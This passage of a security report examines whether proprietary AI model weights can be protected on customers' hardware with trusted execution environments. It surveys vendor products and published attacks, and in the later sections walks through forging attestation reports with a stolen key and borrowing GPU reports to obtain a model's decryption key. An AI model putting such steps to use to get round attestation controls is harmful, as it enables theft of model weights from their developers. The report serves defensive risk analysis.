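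OPAQUE says it has done such a test. According to Pogorelec, the company tried the key exchange with an H100 GPU, and separately with AMD-based and Intel-based confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. This is better evidence than the public suite because real chips produced the reports, but it comes from the company alone. Pogorelec's account also gives no model size or speed. A key exchange on a cloud company's server shows that the parts work together, but not that they keep the weights from the server's owner.

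The company also reports that two independent builds of its software development kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. This helps a recipient check that the software matches its source code, but it is not evidence about the hardware's security.

OPAQUE's manifest can't stop someone who signs reports with an extracted attestation key. OPAQUE doesn't claim to have solved this hardware problem and refers readers to the published research on physical attacks. The specification is still a developer preview, below version 1.0. It requires the server to renew its authorisation regularly, which limits how long a single approval lasts.

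### Two products on offer

Fortanix sells the closest match to the hospital's case. Its Confidential AI, developed with NVIDIA, is for model owners deploying on a customer's premises. Fortanix encrypts the model with a key held in a hardware security module and packages the encrypted model in a CVM image that the owner can send to any number of customers. The customer's server gets access only after both its processor and its GPU pass attestation. The product supports NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs with Intel or AMD processors.

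Fortanix describes the key in the module as "non-exportable", yet also says it releases encryption keys to the TEE. Both can be true if the system uses envelope encryption and only the outer key has to stay in the module. Customers can keep the module on their own premises or use one that Fortanix hosts. For a sealed model, the hosted version seems safer, because the hospital would have no physical access to the device that stores the key.

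Fortanix also promises to revoke the key and stop the workload at the "slightest deviation" from the verified state. This is credible when the server starts, because the broker can withhold the key, but less convincing for an attack on a running model, because the CVM already holds the key.

The best sign of real use is a public endorsement from ElevenLabs, which develops proprietary AI speech models. Kuba Abramczyk, an engineer there, says that working with Fortanix lets the company offer its models to government, healthcare and finance organisations on their own servers. He doesn't name a customer that runs the models this way, and ElevenLabs has a commercial reason to advertise the option before anyone uses it.

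Other companies have started to sell services around Fortanix's system. Spectro Cloud keeps the GPU servers in the state that attestation requires, while Fortanix verifies them and releases the keys. A hospital might well need that help, because an unapproved driver update could stop its model from working.

Corvex (2026), an AI infrastructure company, announced "early availability" of Secure Model Weights in March 2026. It is for developers who run their models on someone else's GPUs, and is meant mainly to keep out the infrastructure provider. Corvex doesn't name any customers.

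Corvex's system combines Intel TDX with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode, and the developer checks the server before releasing a key. Corvex also protects the key handoff with ML-KEM, an encryption method designed to resist future quantum computers. This precaution makes sense for a sealed model because someone who records the handoff today and keeps the encrypted weights could otherwise recover the key once a capable quantum computer exists.

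Some of Corvex's security claims go beyond the evidence. The company says confidential mode provides "hardware-encrypted GPU memory", but Gu and colleagues found that weights have to be in plaintext in GPU memory. Corvex also says the weights are never present in the server's main memory, although they normally pass through the part encrypted for the CVM on their way to the GPU. It may mean only that the weights never appear in main memory unencrypted. Co-founder Seth Demsey calls the protection "a certainty", which no system that depends on a TEE can offer.

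### Gemini on customers' premises

Google has gone furthest in putting a frontier model on customers' premises. In April 2025, it announced that Gemini would run on Google Distributed Cloud, its system for providing cloud services in a customer's data centre (Shirodkar, 2025, *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*). The system comes in a connected version and an air-gapped one, which has no link to outside networks. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* described Gemini as the first proprietary frontier model that customers could run on-premises.

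The air-gapped version of Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud became generally available in August 2025, while the connected version was still in preview, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). The early adopters were three Singaporean government agencies (the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies, GovTech and the Home Team Science and Technology Agency), the Japanese telecoms company KDDI, and Liquid C2.

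It's less clear how much these customers were using it. In its announcement, Google said only that the customers were excited about the benefits. The Home Team agency's chief AI officer said Gemini on the platform "will allow us" to connect its on-premises data with new AI, which suggests the agency had not yet done so.

Who controls the hardware varies. Shirodkar says customers can buy the NVIDIA Blackwell systems through Google or a supplier of their choice, and Dell offers suitable servers, according to its *A Partnership Made for Data Control*. Google markets the platform as fully managed, but Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* also cover customers who don't buy it on a "Google-operated model", to whom Google supplies software updates. A third company can also house the machines. The cloud provider Cirrascale sells access to Gemini on hardware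 in its own data centres, according to StorageNewsletter's *Cirrascale Expands Model Offerings to Include Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud* (2026).

These differences affect the security of the weights. If Google's staff run the system, the customer's administrators may have no routine access to it, even though the machines are in the customer's building. If the customer runs it, Google is in nearly the same position as the developer in the hospital example.

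Google may soon give up even more control over Gemini. In November 2026 it said it planned to bring the model to Google Cloud Dedicated, a service that local partners run for European customers. According to 葉, these partners can run the system for up to 12 months without connecting to Google and can block updates, which would limit Google's ability to end access. Customers can also keep the root encryption keys that protect their data from Google outside its infrastructure, but a sealed model needs a different key, one that protects its weights from the customer. Google hasn't given a launch date, and some deployments, such as those in France, will need separate regulatory approval.

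Most descriptions of confidential computing on the platform are about the customer's data. Kumar, writing for NVIDIA, says it protects prompts and fine-tuning data. IT-Online's *Nvidid, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* (2026) repeats this and adds that even the infrastructure's operators can't see or alter them. NVIDIA came closest to a claim about the model itself in April 2025, when it said that confidential computing also secures "sensitive code in the Gemini models" from unauthorised access.

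Google very probably encrypts the weights as well, since it is unlikely to leave its most valuable models readable on a customer's disks. But Shirodkar's announcement doesn't explain who holds the key or what a server must prove to get it. In an air-gapped data centre, the server can't contact a key broker at Google, so the key has to be stored on site or delivered by hand. The customer would then have both the encrypted model and whatever device protects its key.

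It is also unclear which GPUs early customers used. SiliconANGLE reported in 2025 that the platform used both Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, but in April 2026 IT-Online described Gemini on Blackwell as a preview. Some early customers may therefore have run Gemini on Hopper, which doesn't encrypt traffic between GPUs.

The Gemini deployments are good evidence that a frontier developer will put a proprietary model on other organisations' premises. They are weak evidence about whether the model can be stolen, because government agencies and large companies with contracts to honour are unlikely to attack the hardware, and any that succeeded would have had strong reasons not to disclose it.

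### Hiding the customer's data from the developer

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, uses much the same hardware for a different purpose. The encrypted version of its Model Vault, launched in September 2026, runs Cohere's models in CVMs on a cloud provider's machines, with GPUs in confidential mode. Kerner reports that the aim is to stop both Cohere and the cloud provider from reading what customers send.

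In Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, a program on the customer's side verifies Cohere's deployment before sending any data. It then encrypts each request with a public key whose matching private key exists only inside the TEE, so the machines that pass the request along can't read it. This reverses the check used for a sealed model, where the developer verifies the recipient's server before releasing the decryption key.

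Apple has a similar arrangement with Google, under which it is extending Private Cloud Compute, its system for handling users' AI requests, to Google's servers with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reports that Apple keeps a cryptographic ledger of every Google machine in the system to reduce the risk of supply-chain tampering. A developer of sealed models could likewise release keys only to servers it had registered, but it couldn't rely on a data-centre operator such as Google to guard those servers afterwards.

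Cohere's Model Vault shows that a developer can sell proprietary models running in a TEE as an ordinary service. Cohere's Manoj Govindassamy told Kerner that the encrypted version costs customers no more than the standard one. Cohere presents the product as protection for customers' data, but the TEE should also make it harder for the cloud provider to copy Cohere's weights.

Cohere also says the code inside the TEE is open source and reproducibly built, a practice Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest for confidential inference generally. At launch, however, Kerner said Cohere still planned to open-source the full serving stack.

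### What frontier developers have said

As of December 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have publicly offered or promised to release its frontier weights in sealed form for customers' own hardware. In 2025, TechTarget reported that neither company supported on-premises deployment of its latest models. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* describes Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both released in 2026, as available only through interfaces that their developers control.

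Anthropic has come closest, by co-writing the design paper on confidential inference with Pattern Labs. The paper shows technical interest in protecting weights with TEEs, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to shipping weights to customers. Either company could be negotiating such deals in private, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence about its plans.

Pogorelec writes that customers are asking AI labs for frontier models that run on infrastructure the customers control. Axios reports that the labs are more sceptical of open weights than infrastructure companies are, and that cheap open models could reduce the labs' profit margins. Sealed models would let a lab serve those customers without publishing its weights, but a single theft of the weights could cost it far more than it earned from the new sales.

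## How have processor enclaves been broken through software?

Researchers have repeatedly extracted secret keys from Intel's SGX enclaves using software alone. They have also found flaws in AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, the newer technologies that a large sealed model would use. Most of these attacks require control of the operating system or hypervisor, which the hospital's administrators already have. Vendors have fixed most of the published flaws, but vulnerable machines have sometimes continued to pass attestation for months.

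### How software can see protected data

A TEE encrypts data in main memory, but the processor works on unencrypted data, and the enclave shares many of the processor's internal parts with other programs. One of these parts is the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. When an enclave's data displaces another program's data in the cache, that program runs very slightly slower. An attacker who measures these delays can learn which memory locations the enclave used, but not what they contain.

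The memory locations matter only if they depend on a secret. For example, a program that looks up each word of a prompt in a table accesses a different location for each word. Most of a neural network's arithmetic doesn't have this problem, because a matrix multiplication follows the same steps whatever the weights are, as Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *HyperTheft*. But *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) reports that popular machine-learning software computes many activation functions, the non-linear steps between multiplications, with memory accesses that depend on the input. The attack it describes recovered first-layer weights from SGX enclaves with an average error below 1%. *DNN Latency Sequencing* describes an attack on SGX that extracts a model's architecture, such as the number and types of its layers.

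Speculative execution can also leak the contents of memory. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions will come next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces can remain in the cache or internal buffers, where other software may detect them.

*SoK: SGX.Fail* (van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the published attacks on SGX and recorded who could fix each one. Some attacks infer secrets from which memory locations an enclave accesses, and developers can prevent these by writing software whose memory accesses never depend on a secret. Other attacks read an enclave's contents directly, in some cases even when the enclave isn't running. Developers can't prevent most of these and have to wait for Intel to fix them.

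Encrypted memory can still leak information because AMD SEV, Intel TDX and SGX on newer servers always turn the same value at the same address into the same ciphertext. Yuan and colleagues write this as c = P(v ⊕ m) ⊕ m, where v is the value, m is a mask calculated from the address, P is the cipher and ⊕ combines two numbers bit by bit. For a given address, only v can change between writes, so someone who can read the ciphertext can see when a value repeats. Deng, Li and colleagues say in *CipherH* that this can compromise cryptographic software inside a TEE. *Cipher Steal* (2025) uses the same leak to recover a neural network's inputs, which the attacker would already have in the hospital's case.

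Researchers used host software to read the ciphertext on AMD SEV. TDX returns zeros to outside software that tries this, though someone with physical access could still read the memory bus.

### The main cases

The table's SGX entries up to 2023 draw mainly on van Schaik and colleagues, and the rest on Unmitigated Risk's timeline. The timeline lists no repairs for four of the attacks, though repairs may exist. Microcode is the low-level code inside a processor that carries out its instructions, and vendors can update it.

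| Attack | Year | Target | Access needed | What leaked | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow | 2018 | SGX | Control of the operating system | Enclave memory and attestation keys | Microcode update in 2018, with Hyper-Threading (two programs sharing a core) turned off |
| SGAxe | 2020 | SGX | Control of the operating system | Attestation key | Microcode update in 2020 for the underlying flaw, CacheOut |
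| ÆPIC Leak | 2022 | SGX on Ice Lake and Rocket Lake processors | Control of the operating system | Parts of enclave memory, enough to recover keys | Microcode update in late 2022 |
| Downfall | 2023 | SGX | Software on the same processor | Data in vector registers, which encryption software often uses | Microcode update in 2023, but none for Skylake processors |
| CacheWarp | 2023 | SEV-SNP | Control of the hypervisor | Breaks the protection against tampering | Not in the timeline |
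| TDXdown | 2024 | TDX | Control of the hypervisor | Number of instructions the CVM runs | Not in the timeline |
| StackWarp | 2026 | SEV-SNP on AMD Zen 1 to Zen 5 | Control of the hypervisor | Lets the attacker alter a running CVM | Not in the timeline |
| TDXRay | 2026 | TDX | Software on the host | Users' prompts to a language model, word for word | Not in the timeline |
| SGX root key extraction | 2026 | SGX on Gemini Lake processors | Ability to run arbitrary microcode | The Global Wrapping Key, a root key | None possible, because the key is in hardware fuses |

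Foreshadow and SGAxe are especially serious because they exposed attestation keys. *SGAxe* extracted one from enclaves that Intel had written and signed, and used it to pass off fake enclaves as genuine. An attacker with such a key can forge the report that the key broker relies on, so they don't need to break into a CVM.

CacheWarp and StackWarp let an attacker interfere with a CVM's work. This endangers a sealed model because the interference happens after the CVM has launched and passed its checks. TDXRay is a more serious threat to cloud customers than to a developer, because the prompts it reveals belong to the recipient.

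### The keys to Ultra HD Blu-ray

The closest precedent for a sealed model is the protection of 4K films on Ultra HD Blu-ray discs. Studios sold encrypted films to people who owned the machines that would decrypt them. On PCs, the studios relied on SGX to keep the keys from these buyers.

According to *Full AACSess*, a Chaos Computer Club talk abstract, people regularly defeated the earlier Blu-ray protection by extracting keys from sources such as software updates and PlayStation 3 firmware, while the licensing body, AACS-LA, kept revoking those keys. For 4K discs, AACS-LA kept the specifications secret and demanded stronger protection. Playing the discs on a PC required CyberLink's PowerDVD, Windows 10 and an Intel processor with SGX.

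CyberLink's server sent PowerDVD's enclave its keys after accepting the enclave's attestation report, much as a CVM receives the key to a sealed model. But the server also accepted machines that Intel had marked as out of date because they lacked the update for a known flaw. Refusing them would have forced home users to update their BIOS, the software that starts a PC. Van Schaik and colleagues say that CyberLink favoured usability over security.

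They then exploited that choice by using Foreshadow to extract the attestation key from an unpatched laptop processor. They used the key to sign a report describing a genuine PowerDVD enclave, while actually running CyberLink's key-downloading program outside SGX. The server could not detect this and sent working keys, which the researchers used to play an unmodified disc in VLC, a free video player, on a Linux machine without SGX.

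Van Schaik and colleagues thought the disc encryption was technically well designed and was broken because it relied on SGX. A sealed model's key-release system could fail in the same way even if the developer made no mistakes in the cryptography.

AACS-LA could still revoke leaked keys, but only for future films. Each disc carries data from which approved players can work out its key. The makers of a new disc can exclude players whose keys have leaked, but they can't change discs they have already sold. Van Schaik and colleagues found that the revocation data on published discs excluded 45 players over one series of updates and a block of 1,000 soon afterwards. A developer could similarly refuse to supply its next model to a recipient that had leaked the current one, but it couldn't undo the leak.

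A developer selling to hospitals is in a better position than CyberLink was, because it can insist on updated servers and probably has few enough customers to help them update. But each new flaw would force it to choose between cutting off hospitals that depend on the model and sending keys to servers it knows are vulnerable.

### One seed for a whole network

Secret Network, the other case in the study, did try to keep vulnerable machines out. It is a blockchain that keeps transactions private by processing them inside SGX enclaves. The enclave on every participating computer held the same 32-byte secret, the consensus seed, from which the network derived its decryption keys.

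Before sharing the seed with a new machine, the network checked that the machine was secure against known SGX flaws. This check relied on Intel's attestation service, which still treated machines vulnerable to ÆPIC Leak as trusted after the flaw became public in August 2022. The researchers bought a server with an affected Xeon processor, joined the network and extracted the seed. With it, they could have decrypted every private transaction since the chain began, but they tested this only on their own transactions.

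The network stopped admitting new machines on 4 October 2022, three days after the researchers confirmed the problem. It later moved to a new seed, which protected future transactions but not past ones. *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, on the study's website SGX.Fail, explains that anyone who had joined with a vulnerable machine before the freeze still had the old seed in encrypted form and could extract it at any time. The network's developers estimated that 4% of registered machines were potentially vulnerable, a figure that excludes attackers who had deliberately avoided registering a vulnerable machine.

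Developers of sealed models can avoid part of this problem by never storing the model's key on the recipient's disk, even in encrypted form. If the CVM must fetch the key from the broker at every start, a recipient who learns of a new flaw has to get the key from the broker again. However, a server that is already running may still have the key in memory.

### Why a slow leak is enough

Many side channels leak data slowly. At one bit per second, the hospital's 400 GB model would take about 100,000 years to copy. But the recipient already has the encrypted file and needs only the 256-bit key to decrypt it, which would take just over four minutes to copy at the same rate.

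Secret Network's seed was also 256 bits long. The researchers recovered the key that protected it by reading some of the data that the processor had calculated from that key and working out the rest.

A flaw in the processor alone is enough to expose the key, because the CVM handles the key before the GPU is involved. The CVM could erase the key as soon as it has decrypted the weights, which would leave less time for an attack. But the recipient could restart the server and try again, unless the developer noticed the repeated requests for the key and refused them.

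Van Schaik and colleagues recommend using several keys instead of one master key, so that a single leak exposes less. This helps a blockchain, where different users have different secrets, more than it helps a sealed model, where each key unlocks the same weights.

### HyperTheft: copying a model without its key

HyperTheft is an attempt to steal a model by watching its encrypted memory while it runs. Yuan and colleagues trained a second network to turn the pattern of repeated ciphertext into weights for a new model that does the same job. They didn't try to recover each original weight exactly, because the ciphertext reveals only part of the computation and a few wrong weights among millions can make a network useless.

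Repeated ciphertext is common because some non-linear steps, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, give the same result for many inputs. The attacker trains their own models, and the second network learns from them how these patterns relate to a model's abilities. The attacker needs to know what kind of input the target model takes, such as chest X-rays, and whether it sorts inputs into classes or predicts a number. They don't need its training data, its architecture or any of its answers.

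The researchers tested the method on image classifiers and on a network that predicts share prices. For tasks with two possible answers, a record of one run was enough to produce copies that were 77 to 97% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. In the chest X-ray test, which is the most relevant to the hospital, the original ResNet classifiers were 90 to 95% accurate and the copies were 86 to 89% accurate.

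Sorting photographs into ten classes was harder and required records of at least ten runs. A simple copy of a ResNet classifier was right 68–73% of the time. When the researchers generated 21 versions and combined their answers by vote, accuracy rose to 91–94%.

HyperTheft can also reduce the number of queries needed for distillation, which trains a copy on the target's answers. Matching the target from scratch took at least 80% as many queries as the target had training examples. Starting from HyperTheft's weights reduced this to about 15%.

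These results provide little evidence about whether the method would work on a frontier language model. The hardest task had ten classes, and the method builds a separate copy for each class, whereas a language model chooses each token from tens of thousands. The researchers tested one transformer, an image classifier. They recovered only its attention layers and assumed that the rest of the weights were public. The recordings also covered memory that the processor uses, while a large sealed model does most of its arithmetic on a GPU.

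Yuan and colleagues also simulated the recordings for every network except the transformer, because the most precise recording tool didn't work with AMD's current firmware. They report that the simulation matched the real tool on programs both could handle, and that the attack still worked when the recording missed most of the memory writes.

HyperTheft is therefore a more immediate threat to a small diagnostic model running entirely on a processor. Yuan and colleagues suggest that developers could defend such a model by adding a little random noise to its intermediate results, so that values repeat less often. They expect this to have little effect on accuracy but didn't test it.

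### How vendors restore trust

To repair a flaw like Foreshadow, the vendor writes a microcode update that raises the processor's security version number. The processor derives its secret keys partly from that number, and a machine with an old version can't derive the keys for a newer version. The vendor's attestation service then stops treating machines with the old version as fully trusted. Intel calls this process TCB recovery.

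On the older SGX machines in the SGX.Fail study, the update had to come through the BIOS. An operating system could install the new microcode, but too late in start-up to change the security version. Owners therefore had to wait for their computer or motherboard manufacturer to release a BIOS update.

Van Schaik and colleagues measured how long six manufacturers took to release BIOS updates after the public disclosure of six well-known SGX flaws. They searched the manufacturers' BIOS files, which contained about 173,000 microcode updates. The median manufacturer took 52 days. HP was the fastest at 25 days, and Lenovo the slowest at 125. The real delays were longer, because these figures leave out products that never received an update and the time owners took to install one.

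The median time for a microcode update to reach a BIOS was 98 days for AMD, compared with 61 for Intel. The AMD figure covers all microcode updates, including those unrelated to security, so it is only a rough guide to how quickly AMD's security fixes arrive.

Renewing attestation can take longer still. Researchers told Intel about ÆPIC Leak in December 2021, and the flaw became public on 9 August 2022. Intel planned to finish renewing attestation by 7 March 2023, almost seven months later. After a report from the SGX.Fail researchers, it brought the date forward to 29 November 2022 for some machines and January 2023 for popular servers and desktops. Even the earliest date left 112 days in which an attacker could use a public flaw on a machine that Intel still trusted. According to SGX.Fail, the attack code was also public.

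Intel allows this time so that honest owners can update their machines. A dishonest recipient can use that time to attack, and has no reason to install the update. The developer can shorten the gap by refusing keys to affected processors from the day a flaw becomes public. Secret Network did something similar when it reopened registration only to types of hardware that weren't vulnerable. Under such a policy, a hospital with an affected processor would lose the model at its next restart and have to wait for the update.

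Newer SGX servers should need less time, because Intel now lets the operating system install an update and raise the security version without a new BIOS. This still depends on the processor rejecting fake updates. AMD's processors didn't do so reliably until AMD fixed a flaw in its microcode signatures. Unmitigated Risk dates that flaw to 2025.

### What a repair can't undo

A defender of TEEs could fairly reply that vendors have repaired most of the published flaws. According to van Schaik and colleagues' survey, Intel provided microcode updates for nearly all the attacks it considered its responsibility. If the developer enforces every update on the hospital's server, an administrator would need a flaw that the vendor doesn't know about or hasn't yet repaired, and few people have the skill to find one. There is also no public evidence that anyone except the researchers extracted Secret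 Network's seed, though according to SGX.Fail, nobody can know for certain.

But a repair protects only secrets that haven't leaked yet. Secret Network could replace its seed, but a developer can't take back weights that someone has already copied. A sealed model is at risk from the time somebody first discovers a flaw until vulnerable machines can no longer get or keep the key. Eight months passed between the private report of ÆPIC Leak to Intel and its public disclosure, and others could have found the flaw in that time.

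New attacks have also kept appearing, including attacks on SGX's successors. Unmitigated Risk points out that when SGX was originally used on home computers, an owner who broke it got one film key or media stream. A frontier model is worth far more, so a capable recipient has a stronger reason to look for a new flaw, or to keep the encrypted file and wait for someone else to publish one.

How much a late leak matters depends on why the developer sealed the model. A commercial model loses value as better ones replace it, so two years of protection might last through most of its sales. If the developer sealed the model to prevent misuse of dangerous abilities, a leak after two years could still do great harm. SGX.Fail recommends using SGX to make attacks more difficult, but not relying on it alone. For a sealed model, other defences would include choosing recipients carefully and keeping the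 key broker on the developer's own premises.

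## What can a recipient do with physical access to the hardware?

A recipient who can open the server and controls its operating system can defeat the processor protections that a sealed model relies on. Researchers have done this to current Intel and AMD servers with devices that cost less than $1,000. In an attack called TEE.fail, they extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. A recipient with such a key could get a model's decryption key from the broker without running a TEE. Intel and AMD say their TEEs aren't meant to stop attacks of this kind.

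### Five attacks on the server's memory

An owner can alter one of the server's memory modules, or fit a small circuit board called an interposer between the module and its slot. The interposer can record or change what passes over the memory bus, the connection between the memory and the processor.

The table compares four such attacks from 2024 and 2025 with DDRop, which became public in September 2026. Today's servers use DDR5 memory, and DDR4 is the previous generation.

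| Attack | Memory type | Equipment cost | Access required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | Depends on a settings chip on the module | $10 | The settings chip | Breaks SEV-SNP's memory protection |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Under €50 | Motherboard, briefly | Reads and changes SGX memory, and also affects AMD SEV |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Memory slot | Breaks SGX attestation |
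| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Memory slot and control of the operating system | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD CVM |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Memory slot, briefly, and control of the host software | Reads a TDX CVM's memory and forges measurements, with more limited effects on SEV-SNP |

The BadRAM attack uses a memory module that reports a false size, which misleads the processor into exposing encrypted memory, according to SecurityWeek. Intel and AMD have since released software fixes, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university whose researchers worked on BadRAM and Battering RAM. Battering RAM makes two memory addresses point to the same location, and *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) notes that it evades the start-up checks for this. WireTap only monitors the memory bus, and SecurityWeek reports that its equipment came from second-hand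 electronics.

The DDRop attack drops chosen writes to memory, leaving the old data in place. The processor can't check whether encrypted data is the latest version, so it reads the old data as if it were current. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used this to switch a running TDX confidential virtual machine into debug mode, copy its memory in plaintext, and restore its original state so that its attestation status didn't change. A recipient could therefore copy a sealed model's weights even after the model had passed every check at start-up.

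The researchers also replaced the launch measurement of a CVM they had started. This would defeat the check that stopped the hospital's engineer after she changed one line of the inference server. With DDRop, someone could run her modified image, or one that copies the weights to a disk, and the processor would sign a report containing the approved measurement.

The $159 doesn't include research or assembly work. But *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the team has released its designs and code. A later attacker therefore wouldn't have to repeat the research.

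### How TEE.fail gets an attestation key

Earlier researchers estimated that equipment for monitoring a memory bus cost about $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues examined whether hobbyists could afford it, and built a working device from second-hand parts for less than $1,000.

Like HyperTheft, TEE.fail works because repeated data produces repeated ciphertext. AMD's newest processors hide that ciphertext from host software, as Intel TDX does, but a device on the memory bus can still record it.

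The device can reveal secrets without breaking the cipher. Suppose a program works through a secret number one digit at a time and fetches an entry from a small table for each digit. An eavesdropper who has seen the encrypted form of every entry can recognise which one the program fetches and so learn the digit. Software that signs messages often uses its secret key in a similar way, and Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel key from a single signing operation.

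That key belonged to an Intel-written enclave that uses it to certify the machine's attestation keys. The researchers used it to certify their own attestation keys and could then sign a report describing any SGX or TDX environment, even on a processor with no TEE. The machine they took the key from had every update, and Intel's attestation service rated it fully trusted.

An attacker needs the device only once. The researchers built one version to fit in a 17-inch briefcase so that it could be smuggled into a data centre. Goodin (2025) points out in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that people attacking their own servers don't need stealth and can use larger equipment.

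On AMD's Zen 5 processors, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, an encryption library, running inside a CVM. They did not report extracting AMD's attestation keys this way. But a recipient might not need those keys, because the CVM holds the private key that opens the broker's message. Whether the same method would expose that private key depends on the software that uses it.

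They also tested the attack on copies of real services, including Secret Network, the blockchain whose master key van Schaik and colleagues had extracted in 2022. They obtained the master key again, this time by reading a machine's private key directly from its enclave. This did not require forging a report, so better protection for attestation keys would not have prevented it.

The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research, though a recipient who attacked its own server would probably not disclose it.

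### From a stolen attestation key to a stolen model

A leaked page of memory usually exposes very little, because pages are typically 4 kilobytes and the hospital's 400 GB model fills about 100 million of them. A thief would have to repeat the attack for every page, unless one of the leaked pages contained the model's key.

A recipient with a stolen attestation key can instead use an ordinary computer to request the model's key from the broker. The broker sends a nonce. The recipient writes a report that contains the nonce, the approved image's measurement and a public key of its own, and signs it with the stolen key. The report passes the broker's checks on the processor, so the broker encrypts the model's key with the recipient's public key and sends it. The recipient can then decrypt the file the developer delivered, with no enclave or CVM.

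The start would look normal to the developer. The attestation key would also keep working for later models, and for other developers' models if their brokers accept the same processor. Anyone who held the key could sell forged reports to recipients who couldn't carry out the physical attack themselves.

Intel certifies these keys for particular processors, so it can revoke a stolen key if it learns of the theft. A broker that accepts only registered processors would also refuse reports from any other chip, but this would not stop a recipient from attacking the registered processor in its own server.

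*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a software-only attack that extracted the root attestation seed from EPYC Milan, an older AMD server processor. The processor derives its attestation keys for different firmware versions from that seed, so a firmware update probably can't restore trust in a chip whose seed has leaked.

### Borrowed GPU reports

The broker also requires a GPU report, but TEE.fail got past that check too. According to Goodin, NVIDIA's reports don't identify the CVM that is using the GPU. Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation with a report from a GPU in a different computer, then ran a language-model interface without any TEE protection.

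The nonce doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can forward it to the other computer and get a fresh report. If the processor's report is forged, the approved software that should request a report from the right GPU may not be running.

A recipient of a sealed model already owns a suitable GPU, so it would need to forge only the processor report. It could submit that alongside a genuine GPU report, receive the key in an unprotected environment and decrypt the weights there. Tying the GPU's report to the CVM would still help a developer control which machines run its model, since one GPU's reports could otherwise be used for several machines.

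It's unclear whether NVIDIA has fixed this. In 2025 it promised Goodin further details once the research was published. Related work suggests that a fix would be difficult. Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden led a study of attested connections, which use an attestation report to show what is at the other end. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to another machine, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). This shows that adding an identifier may not be enough, although the study didn't cover NVIDIA's GPU reports. Developers should have NVIDIA confirm whether it has fixed the problem for the GPU and driver they plan to approve.

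### What "out of scope" means when the recipient owns the server

Intel says its server memory encryption was never meant to withstand an interposer. It says the encryption gives limited secrecy against physical attackers and no protection against altered or replayed data. Intel therefore treated WireTap and Battering RAM as outside the protection it promises and did not plan to register them as vulnerabilities. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the newer attack doesn't change this position. An Intel spokesman told Goodin that fuller protection would add significant cost and that the company was looking for a better balance.

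AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations for TEE.fail, and it says the same about a different physical attack in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. AMD told Goodin that SEV-SNP can help against someone reading memory chips after the power is off, but not against interference with the memory bus while a CVM is running. Intel and AMD both place DDRop outside their threat models, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

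NVIDIA has been less consistent about physical attacks. Goodin found that NVIDIA claimed confidential computing protects against "anyone with physical access to the servers", although its reference architecture excludes physical attacks. In response to TEE.fail, NVIDIA said that physical controls, together with trust controls such as Intel TDX, reduce the risk to GPUs. These controls give the developer of a sealed model little protection, because TEE.fail breaks TDX and the recipient manages the physical controls.

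The vendors exclude physical attacks from their threat model, which is reasonable for a cloud service with guarded data centres. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, says that the design trusts whoever hosts the hardware not to attack the chips physically. It argues that the recent attacks confirm the vendors were right to exclude physical attacks.

When the recipient owns the server, the developer is trusting the party it wants to keep out. HD Moore, a security researcher, told Goodin he was surprised that Intel and AMD would exclude physical access "when it's the entire point". Calling it the entire point is fair for a sealed model but too strong for cloud computing, where TEEs also keep out remote attackers and dishonest administrators.

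If the vendor treats an attack as out of scope, there may be no update for the key broker to require, so the vulnerable machine still passes the broker's checks. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that microcode can't change the memory encryption in its existing processors. A developer therefore can't expect to solve the problem by requiring updated servers.

The Confidential Computing Consortium's standard is that attacks should not be economically worthwhile. The equipment for the TEE.fail attack costs about a thirtieth as much as one H100. Skilled labour would cost much more than the equipment, but probably far less than training a frontier model.

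### How the risk grows with the number of recipients

If each of N recipients has the same chance p of extracting the weights, and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If, for illustration, each of 200 recipients independently had a 1% chance of extracting the model, the chance that at least one would extract it would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

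| Chance for each recipient | 10 recipients | 50 recipients | 200 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | Over 99.9% |

To keep the risk of at least one extraction below 10% with 200 recipients, the developer would need each recipient's chance of extracting the model to be below about 1 in 1,900. If each recipient's chance were 1%, the developer could supply only ten. If that 1% were a yearly chance, the risk of at least one extraction among 200 recipients would be 99.8% over three years.

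Nobody has measured p for a sealed model, and recipients' outcomes wouldn't be independent. Many might fail for the same reason, such as the lack of a published, workable attack on their type of server. This would make the chance of at least one success lower than the formula gives. A published attack with working code could then raise every recipient's chance at once.

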